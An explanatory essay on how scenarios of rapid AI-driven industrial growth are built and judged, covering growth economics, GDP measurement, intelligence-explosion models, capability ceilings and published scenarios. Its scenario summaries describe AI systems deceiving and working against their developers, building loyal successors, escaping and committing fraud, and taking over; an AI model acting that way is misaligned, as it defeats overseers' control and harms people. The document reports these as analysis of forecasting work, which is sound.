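# Fast industrial growth from human-level AI when regulation works and alignment is solved: how such scenarios are built and judged

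## The scenario, its terms and where it came from

An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Some forecasters expect one to follow the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work skilled people do, at a competitive cost, without far exceeding the best of them. They describe several years in which AI, working through robots and data centres, expands industry many times faster than any economy has grown before. Their forecast assumes that AI stays near human level for those years, that governments regulate the dangerous parts and leave the rest alone, and that the AI systems do what people ask.

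Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, outlines the physical side of the scenario. Firms can assign jobs to AI systems as they would to skilled contractors, and the same systems control robot arms, excavators and cranes. A robot body costs tens of thousands of dollars, about as much as a car, and could earn that back in about six weeks by working around the clock. Investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building crews. Growth still starts slowly, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production climbs from near zero to tens of millions of units. After that, physical output doubles roughly every year. In the full scenario, all of this happens under an agreed limit on AI capability, factories and power plants are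 allowed to be built, and the machines build what their owners ordered.

### The conditions and the result

Most of the literature uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean something close to human-level AI, and Binder defines it in nearly the same terms. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human experts at virtually every task. But the two can overlap, because, as the White House points out in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AGI that can do every human task at computer speed is already superintelligent. Anyone who builds a scenario on human-level AI therefore has to explain why AI stays at that level. One explanation is a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, which the parties can raise over time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China adopt one and delay superintelligence to 2040.

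Targeted regulation means rules that address specific dangers, such as training the most capable AI, and leave ordinary use and construction largely free. In this scenario, the rules must limit AI capability enough to prevent superintelligence from arriving early, while still allowing robots into factories so that the growth can happen.

Solved alignment means that AI reliably does what it is meant to do. The scenario needs this only for human-level systems. Assuming it for superintelligence too would be a much bigger claim.

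The result, several years of very fast industrial growth, is separate from these conditions. Machines with bad goals could also build factories quickly, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, lists an earlier AI takeover among the dangers of a fast industrial build-up. Every condition could also hold and growth still disappoint, for example if robots were expensive to make or slow to improve. Binder's calculation assumes only a given level of AI and state of technology. He expects regulation to slow the build-out but doubts that it could stop it, and his arithmetic doesn't depend on alignment. The conditions describe a world where the growth is orderly and nothing stranger overtakes it.

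Full automation means that AI and robots can do all the work needed for production, cognitive and physical. Human-level AI is not yet full automation, since someone still has to build the robots. Binder thinks the gap is small, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a machine by remote control.

### Output, capital and growth

Output is what an economy produces in a year. Capital is the stock of things that help produce it, such as factories, machines, power lines and computers. Investment is the part of output that goes into new capital rather than consumption, and some of it only replaces worn-out capital. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP removes the effect of changes in the general price level, and gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

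Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that economists' growth models combine capital, labour and technology to produce output. It matters which of these a society can increase by reinvesting its output. It can build more machines this way, but in modern economies it can't add workers, because richer people do not have more children.

Growth depends heavily on how much output is reinvested. In an invented example, a stock of machines worth 100 produces 60 worth of goods a year and loses 10 to wear. If people consume four-fifths of the 60, which is about the share Binder gives for today's economy, 12 remains for investment and the stock grows by 2 percent. If they reinvest everything, it grows by 50 percent. Nobody does that now because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff the extra factories. Once robots can staff them, labor no longer limits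 growth, and the pace depends on how fast the machine economy can copy itself. The maximum growth rate, or Von Neumann rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is how fast the stock of factories and machines can grow if all output beyond running needs is reinvested.

Construction lags and weak links can keep actual growth below that maximum. A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a factory or power plant and its first output. A weak link is a task that limits total output because it is hard to speed up and hard to replace.

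Growth rates this high are easier to understand as doubling times. For a continuous growth rate *g*, meaning growth that compounds at every moment, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, uses US industrial data to calculate a maximum continuous rate of 0.59 a year if plants run as hard as they would in an emergency, and 0.95 if they never stop. Output would double in 1.2 years at the first rate and in about nine months at the second. Because growth compounds, a continuous rate of 0.59 raises output by 80 percent over twelve months, not 59 percent, by the formula e^*g* − 1.

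Growth as fast as this scenario describes has no historical precedent. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred, during the Industrial Revolution, to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Since 1900, income per head in the richest economies has grown at about 2 percent a year, with no sign of speeding up. The fastest sustained growth on record came in East Asia. Japan in the 1960s and China for some three decades after 1980 averaged around 10 percent a year, and China's best single years reached about 15. Both countries were catching up by adopting technology developed elsewhere and moving workers from farms to factories, and their growth slowed as both sources diminished.

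| Case | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World, distant past | 0.03% | about 2,300 years |
| World, before the Industrial Revolution | 0.3% | about 230 years |
| World, recent | 3% | 23 years |
| Japan and China in their fast decades | 10% | 7 years |
| China's best single years | 15% | 5 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Maximum growth rate, emergency running | 80% | 1.2 years |
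| Maximum growth rate, running without pause | 159% | 9 months |

Explosive growth, as Davidson defined the term, means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Over five years, growth of 3 percent a year makes an economy 16 percent bigger, while a continuously compounded rate of 59 percent a year makes it 19 times as big.

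### Why GDP is a poor gauge

Some scenarios like this one include a GDP forecast, but real GDP growth can be low even when industrial output is growing fast. Statisticians calculate it by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. Suppose machinery takes a tenth of spending and doubles in a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Real growth is then just under 12 percent. If machines become so cheap that they take only a hundredth of spending, measured growth falls to about 3 percent, even though machinery output still doubles every year.

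New goods cause a deeper problem, because they can make people better off while slowing real GDP growth. The economist Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy with only one good, food, which grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1 percent a year. People have all the food they would have had anyway, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

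GDP can also overstate gains in prosperity. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, Trammell describes an economy whose only good is the horse. Measured consumption doubles whenever the number of horses does, without limit, but no number of horses gives anyone the standard of living of a middle-class American today. He concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

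Trammell's objection to GDP is based on the fact that people spend their money differently as they grow richer. It would still apply if GDP included housework and free software, whose omission is a familiar complaint. Statisticians can fill those gaps, at least in principle, by asking people what they would pay. He grants that GDP works well for comparing countries in a given year, or one country across decades. But it fails for ranking possible futures, which is what forecasters want to use it for.

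The problem is already visible on a small scale. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 140 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, they estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year, because the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by about 94 percent annually. Beyond the investment in data centres, little of this shows up in GDP, partly because most AI output is an input to other products, and national accounts subtract such inputs. The 2,000 percent figure is doubtful because it relies on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that nobody knows how well those track economic value. But official statistics have missed smaller changes. They cite an estimate that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation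 by 2.3 percentage points a year because it didn't account for mobile phones.

For these reasons some modellers leave GDP aside and count physical things. Binder tracks electricity, robots and machinery, and doesn't convert them into GDP because the boom would drastically change the prices needed for the conversion. Davidson and Hadshar measure how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. Combining different physical goods into one measure also requires weights, such as how many tonnes of steel equal one chip factory. The choice of weights makes no difference at the maximum growth rate, because every industry then grows at the same pace, but it matters during the build-up, when robots multiply far faster than power stations. A count of machines is also a poor measure of living standards, since an economy growing at its maximum rate makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, with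 nothing left over for consumers.

"Output doubles every year" and "GDP doubles every year" are different claims, because physical output could double while real GDP, as statisticians measure it, grew much more slowly.

### Two kinds of explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research faster. In an industrial explosion, factories build more factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction between machines that self-improve and machines that self-replicate. On their reading of the growth models, automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it by itself.

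Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to start earlier and run faster than the industrial explosion. Office and laboratory work leaves far more data to learn from than manual work does, and it avoids the difficulties of acting in the physical world. A developer who has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but building a million robots would take years even with a perfect design. They also estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots every one to four years.

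If that's right, fast industrial growth from AI that stays near human level won't happen by default. Somebody has to hold back the intelligence explosion while the industrial explosion goes ahead. That gets harder as industry grows, because the growth provides more energy and chips that could be used to train better AI.

The phrase "takeoff speed" causes much confusion because it can mean either how quickly AI moves from limited usefulness to human level and beyond, or how quickly the economy changes as AI improves. A scenario with a capability ceiling has a slow takeoff in AI capability and a fast one in the economy.

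### A short history

Robin Hanson built an early growth model of machine intelligence in 2001. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in the model jumps from 4.3 percent a year to something on the order of 40 percent once machines do most jobs.

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, connected the idea to long-run history. More output once led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. The report argued that AI could restart this loop by doing the work of people.

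In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides, regulation and alignment among them, and found none that ruled explosive growth out.

Davidson and Hadshar named the industrial explosion in 2025 and divided it into three stages: AI-directed human workers, robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In 2026 *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaced rough estimates with government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 US industries buys from the others.

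Full scenarios followed within months. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blogger's account of it, reports double-digit and even triple-digit yearly GDP growth. Growth is much slower in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute released in September. Its extreme case has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030.

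## Setting the level of AI and the date the growth starts

Anyone building a scenario of this kind has to decide what the AI can do, when it arrives, and why it doesn't soon become far more capable. Binder assumes that it doesn't, without giving a reason, which is reasonable when the question is how fast factories can copy themselves. A scenario that covers several years of events also has to explain why AI stops improving so quickly, because recent trends suggest that it would become far more capable.

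*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, follows those trends to the point where AI systems do as much research as people. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 percent for human research. Some of that effort would go into making better AI, so AI would stay at human level for five years only if something held it back. The usual candidates are a government-enforced ceiling, research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a shortage of computing power.

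### The feedback loop

An intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI. Ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress needs more effort than the last. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how many times research efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, a number usually written *r*. If *r* is above 1, efficiency rises by more than enough to offset the added difficulty and progress speeds up, while below 1 the gains are too small and the loop dies down.

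Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more research labour, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

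For a case with *r* above 1, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates from three subfields of AI research and give an *r* of about 1.4. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next takes 76 percent as long. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

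In an example of a case below 1, the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but λ is 0.7 and β is 1. Each doubling then takes 23 percent longer than the one before, so the ninth takes two years and all nine take almost nine years.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
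| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 123% | 8.9 years | about a sixth of the starting pace |

The fast case can't continue for long, because its doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

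### Diminishing returns

An *r* below 1 might not be enough to keep AI at human level. In the 0.7 case, software efficiency still rises about a hundredfold in the first five years, without any extra chips. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training computation (the raw amount, adjusted for better algorithms) as GPT-2. Over that range, models went from producing grammatical nonsense to answering hard questions about science and law. A hundredfold gain is two of the five or six factors of ten between those models.

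The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. Chan and colleagues took theirs from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with a 90 percent range of 0.38 to 2.7 for one of the three subfields. The gains behind these numbers came while computing power was growing fast, so some may be due to more chips rather than better ideas, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out the improvements developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) looked at older estimates and called runaway software growth plausible but unproven.

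Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks a single *r* hides the real problem because it combines capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, with efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. The loop needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. He finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as the older models of the loop imply.

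His central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns and 1.07 for efficiency returns, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the latter. The loop takes off in 49 percent of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty he can trace comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The loop never takes off in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

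AI systems may also run out of easy discoveries sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and takes the low-hanging fruit. An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits this comparison. According to The Decoder, METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. A public project had already made this training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and the AI models started from a record near the end of that series. With budgets of up to $10,000, they made only small contributions. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement.

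Diminishing returns could slow AI down, but a scenario builder can't assume they will keep it at human level. In Tadepalli's model, the chance that the loop takes off is close to even, and progress continues for years even when it doesn't.

### Limited computing power

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, and extra researchers wouldn't help much. The article cites a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing power would make work on the Gemini models about five times faster. Every copy of an AI researcher takes up chips that could have run an experiment, so if its ideas are no better than those of the best people, the company should run no copies at all.

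Companies have since behaved differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, but a company short of chips wouldn't use them this way if it thought the AI copies were worthless.

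In theory, the outcome depends on whether research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, chips are hard to replace, and adding researchers raises total research effort only up to a limit. An explosion from software alone would then require past discoveries to speed up new ones so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could have set it off. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical estimates rule this out. If σ is above 1, an explosion looks possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure σ as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell.

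Whatever the value of σ, a chip shortage is an odd thing for this scenario to rely on, since the scenario is about industry multiplying. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the world's AI computing capacity of about 3.3 times a year. In a podcast with Sevilla, a fellow researcher at Epoch AI, Edelman expects the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, down from five. Even at a factor of three, it would rise more than 200-fold in five years. A shortage could plausibly hold AI back while new chip plants are being built, but the industrial boom would then end it.

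### An enforced ceiling

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on an enforced ceiling on AI capabilities, which doesn't weaken automatically as industry grows. Chan and colleagues write that governments would need tools such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, methods for verifying that companies and countries comply, and the power to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Monitoring is the hard part, because companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate much of their research before any outsider noticed.

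A cap on the computation used in a training run is relatively easy to check, but it would not hold AI at a fixed level, because algorithms keep improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that they become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years after the cap took effect would match one that would have needed more than 200 times as much computation at the start. A lasting ceiling therefore has to limit what the systems can do or the research that improves them, and both are harder to measure than computation.

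Politics can slow AI. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. But people who object to data centres may also object to robot factories, which the scenario needs in large numbers.

The ceiling is still the best of the three reasons, because only it could hold for years during an industrial boom. A low *r* would make the ceiling easier to enforce, since a company that secretly broke the rules would gain less each month.

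### Where the loop stood in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already speed up without any more people or chips. In their model, it could if the product of three effects exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With these values, progress speeds up if one additional point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

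The actual gain per point looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent a point, whereas 15 percent a point would have made them roughly nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they judge that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

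They also think it is getting stronger, and an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's experience fits the cautious reading. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code the company approved in May 2026, but the company has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Writing code is only one part of research, so faster coding speeds up the whole process less when the other parts don't keep up.

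### Takeoff models and arrival dates

In 2023, Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff in AI capability. It tied AI ability to the computing power behind it and estimated how long AI would take to go from doing 20 percent of human tasks to doing all of them. Inference Magazine summarises the estimate as four years, a figure now mainly of historical interest. *GATE* (2025), a later model of automation, adds an upper limit on how efficient AI software can become. The default limit is 10,000 times the level at the start of 2025, but the range runs from 50 times to 100 million times, so the limit is close to a guess. The 2026 models of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues give conditions for acceleration that a company could check against its own data, but no timetable.

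Forecasts of the arrival date differ widely. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has human-level AI arriving in 2027. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and find that AI would be able to complete AI research projects of several months by mid-2028, though they call the extrapolation tentative. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Edelman, in the podcast with Sevilla, thinks AI could write all code by the end of the decade but doesn't predict that every engineer will be out of a job by then. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

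These people are not all forecasting the same thing. Binder means AI that can do people's work in general, at a competitive cost. An AI that can build its successor might still fail at much of that work. If everyone used the same definition, the gap would shrink but not disappear.

The date also affects how believable it is that AI stays at human level. Forecasts of early arrival often assume a strong feedback loop, which makes AI unlikely to stop there. Late dates fit better with a weak loop. A scenario in which human-level AI arrives in 2028 and stays at that level for a decade needs a reason why fast progress stopped just then, and that reason will almost certainly be the ceiling.

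### From remote work to robots

Most of these dates are about work at a computer, but industrial growth needs machines that can weld, dig and assemble. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run such machines, because those jobs already require the relevant skills. Mechanical engineering and animation, for example, need real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will move.

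He adds evidence that good control can make up for crude hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Robots would also need less dexterity in a factory designed for machines, because tools can be attached directly to their arms.

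One objection is about data. Language models learned from the internet, and recent gains in mathematics and coding came from letting models make attempts that a computer could check quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that other fields may depend on slower, noisier and costlier feedback from the real world. For example, a robot learning to handle castings may have to wait for a new one after dropping one. Cunningham and colleagues model a related case, in which AI improves rapidly at developing algorithms but much more slowly at other economically useful work. AI research could then accelerate sharply while robots still had trouble handling cables.

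The dexterity and durability of robots are also in doubt. Remote manipulators show that skilled remote work is possible, but they are weak evidence that it can match a worker's speed, because people used them where nobody could be physically present. Binder himself calls robot hands only "fairly good", and the hands would also have to survive years of factory work around the clock.

Binder reports that the robots of 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating machines. Language models also direct robot arms, drones and robot dogs. This is progress in general-purpose control, but running a foundry is much harder than folding laundry, so these robots don't settle the argument.

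Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as remote work. If it includes operating a robot, then an AI that can't do so hasn't reached human level, and Binder's conclusion follows almost by definition. But an AI that can also run machinery may arrive years later than forecasts for coding or AI research suggest. A scenario builder who uses those forecasts for the arrival date while assuming the AI can operate robots leaves out those years.

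### Superhuman inventions in a human-level scenario

Scenario writers can easily assume human-level AI and then give it inventions that only superintelligence could produce. Binder avoids this by assuming existing production methods, though he says that assumption would fail within a few doublings of the economy. By then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would be inventing things.

Human-level AI in large numbers could invent a lot. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. So the scenario can include new technology, but it has to account for the work of running experiments, waiting for results and building prototypes that fail. Tadepalli's point about students applies here too, since a very large number of competent researchers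 may never make some discoveries.

The builder can check each new technology in the scenario by asking whether that many good human engineers could have developed it by that date. Output that doubles every year with existing American production methods passes this test, but robots that double every week fail it unless the builder can explain how anyone designed and tested them. A builder who can't explain this should remove the robots or admit that the scenario contains superintelligence.

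Other critics say such scenarios are too slow. Davidson and Hadshar used animals as a guide to how fast self-copying machines could eventually double. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some readers objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible design, so a superintelligence could probably find a faster one. It might also develop nanotechnology in a laboratory and skip most of the years of robot factories.

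This criticism may well be right if superintelligence exists, but it doesn't apply to a scenario in which AI stays at human level. If AI passes human level in the third year, the growth figures for the fourth and fifth years could be far too low, and more careful arithmetic about factories wouldn't correct them.

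## Writing regulation and alignment in as conditions

For AI to stay near human level for years while robots run industry, regulation has to hold AI at that level, and alignment has to be solved so that people can trust the robots to work unsupervised. Some scenario writers build in these conditions by telling a story that splits at a single decision. Others list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values and work through the combinations. Either method can leave out the combination a reader most wants to know about.

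### One vote and two endings

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most of its research during 2027. By September its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

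In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and superintelligence arrives by December 2027. The following year the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive the usual red tape. By the end of 2028, factories in the zones make a million robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy speeds it up. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

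In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending, and people stay in control. Industrial growth is much the same. Both countries announce special zones in February 2028, and production is on course for a million robots a month by the middle of the year, earlier than in the race ending.

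Both endings describe GDP growth as "stratospheric". The only figure given is that growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold. Starting from 3 percent a year, growth would rise to about 95 percent, so GDP would nearly double each year.

In *AI 2027*, alignment determines who survives the growth but barely affects its speed. This is more an assumption than a finding, since the AI Futures Project uses the same passage on robot doubling times for both endings. The scenario also doesn't cover what would happen if AI capability stayed at human level. AI passes that level within months in both endings, and the two governments agree on a treaty only once superintelligence exists.

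### Working through combinations

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five main scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ on two variables: whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Regulation and alignment instead come in at an earlier stage, when the think tank worked with nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. Its researchers discarded combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

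The regulation parameter is "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding agreement restricting the development of AI above some threshold. The alignment parameter is "yes" if someone knows a method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when the AI is too capable for people to judge its work. This definition is demanding, because a world where human-level robots are trustworthy but nobody knows how to align superintelligence would count as a "no", even though it could have the industrial boom.

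The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, rates each scenario from 1 to 5 on capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Unlike a yes-or-no parameter, a scale can represent rules that partly work. But the security scale combines whether AI acts as intended with whether criminals can misuse it. The scenarios also deliberately leave out any action by the UK government, including domestic regulation, so that officials can test their own policies against them, which makes sense for the intended users.

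| Scenario | Regulation | Alignment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | No ceiling | Fails | "Stratospheric", robot economy doubling in a year or less |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | No ceiling before superintelligence | Solved | "Stratospheric" |
| Centre for Future Generations, Licensed utopia | Treaty with a ceiling that rises over time | Solved | 4–5% a year in developed countries, later 7% worldwide |
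| Centre for Future Generations, The cognitive revolution | No ceiling | Mostly holds | Double digits worldwide |
| Centre for Future Generations, Multipolar world | Sweeping limits after a nuclear standoff | Not settled | AI's economic potential frozen |
| Centre for Future Generations, Silicon blackmail | Open models restricted, large firms dominant | People still supervise AI | US growth one point higher |
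| UK government, Augmented Growth | International standards | Systems mostly secure | A boom |
| UK government, Take-Off | Safety neglected in a race | Fails | "Substantial" |

Licensed utopia is the closest of these scenarios to a world where both conditions hold. Its growth rate of 7 percent, which doubles output in about ten years, is far below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. This is weak evidence that a treaty prevents most of the growth, because Licensed utopia also lacks the mass-scale robot factories that open at the end of 2029 in The cognitive revolution. Its growth comes mostly from medicine, materials, energy and office work, and the missing robots may explain more of the gap than the treaty does.

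Augmented Growth also combines roughly human-level AI with international standards and an economic boom. But people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, which would be hard to sustain if industry doubled every year. Neither organisation estimates how likely its scenarios are.

### Four cases

It helps to separate the conditions and follow growth under each combination of them. In the table below, regulation counts as working if the ceiling holds and governments still let people build factories. Solved alignment means only that human-level AI is aligned.

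| Case | Growth path | Argued steps | Assumed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation works, alignment solved | Slow start while robots are scarce, then output doubles about once a year until physical limits slow it | The doubling time follows from industrial data; trusted machines need few human checkers | The ceiling lasts for years; the governments enforcing it also permit construction |
| Regulation works, alignment unsolved | Similar start, then growth slows as human checkers run short | If people must do a fixed share of the work, total output has a limit | Checkers catch misbehaviour; governments keep the ceiling even as growth disappoints |
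| Regulation fails, alignment solved | Without a ceiling, AI passes human level and industry may grow even faster; with rules that are too strict, growth stalls | AI research may feed on itself; factories need permits and power | Alignment keeps working as AI becomes more capable |
| Regulation fails, alignment unsolved | Fast growth until AI takes over, or until an accident leads to bans | AI with bad goals can still want factories; accidents create pressure for bans | Which comes first, and how soon |

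Both endings of *AI 2027* are cases without a ceiling. Its race ending is the clearest example of fast growth under misaligned AI, which has its own reasons to build. Most of the new capacity in the zones is used to build more capacity.

The combination of working regulation and unsolved alignment may not last. In Unstable pause, an ending written by the Centre for Future Generations, the United States and China ban the public release of more capable models. Outside researchers then can't study the systems they are trying to align, so alignment falls further behind. In 2031 the American president allows a limited twelve-month trial of AI research agents, and China starts its own within days. A ceiling meant to allow time for alignment could fail in the same way if that time isn't used well.

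The case where both conditions hold has the best-supported calculations, because they can be based on data from existing factories. Its politics are the least certain part, since no government has ever had to manage industry growing that fast.

### How regulation slows growth and protects it

A ceiling on AI capability slows growth because AI held near human level designs better robots and factories more slowly than superintelligence would. A limit on production slows growth more directly, and its effect depends on whether it caps the number of robots added each year or the percentage increase. Suppose a country has 10 million robots and allows its factories to make 10 million more each year. The stock doubles in the first year, but going from 40 million to 80 million takes four years, because the limit makes growth linear instead of exponential. A rule that let the stock grow by at most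 50 percent a year would be slower at first but would keep growth exponential.

Regulation can also protect growth by preventing accidents that lead to much harsher rules. In the diplomacy scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, copies of an AI agent called Nova escape and steal about $140,000, mostly through online fraud. The sum is trivial for a large economy, but the US president responds by asking AI companies to pause further deployments. The scenario is fictional, so it is only evidence of what its writers find plausible, but it illustrates how the political consequences of an accident could be far greater than the damage.

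Whether rules raise or lower growth overall depends on how much they slow industry and how likely a ban would be without them. Suppose output doubles every 12 months without rules and every 15 months with them. After five years, it is 32 times its starting level without rules and 16 times with them. Suppose also that, without rules, an accident after two years might lead to a three-year ban on expansion, leaving output at 4 times its starting level. The rules then produce higher output on average only if the chance of such a ban is above 57 percent. If the doubling time with rules is 13 months instead, the threshold falls to about 27 percent.

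These numbers don't include the harm from the accident, which is usually the main reason for having rules. They also depend on the rules always preventing the ban. But they show why the growth argument for regulation is much stronger for light rules than for heavy ones.

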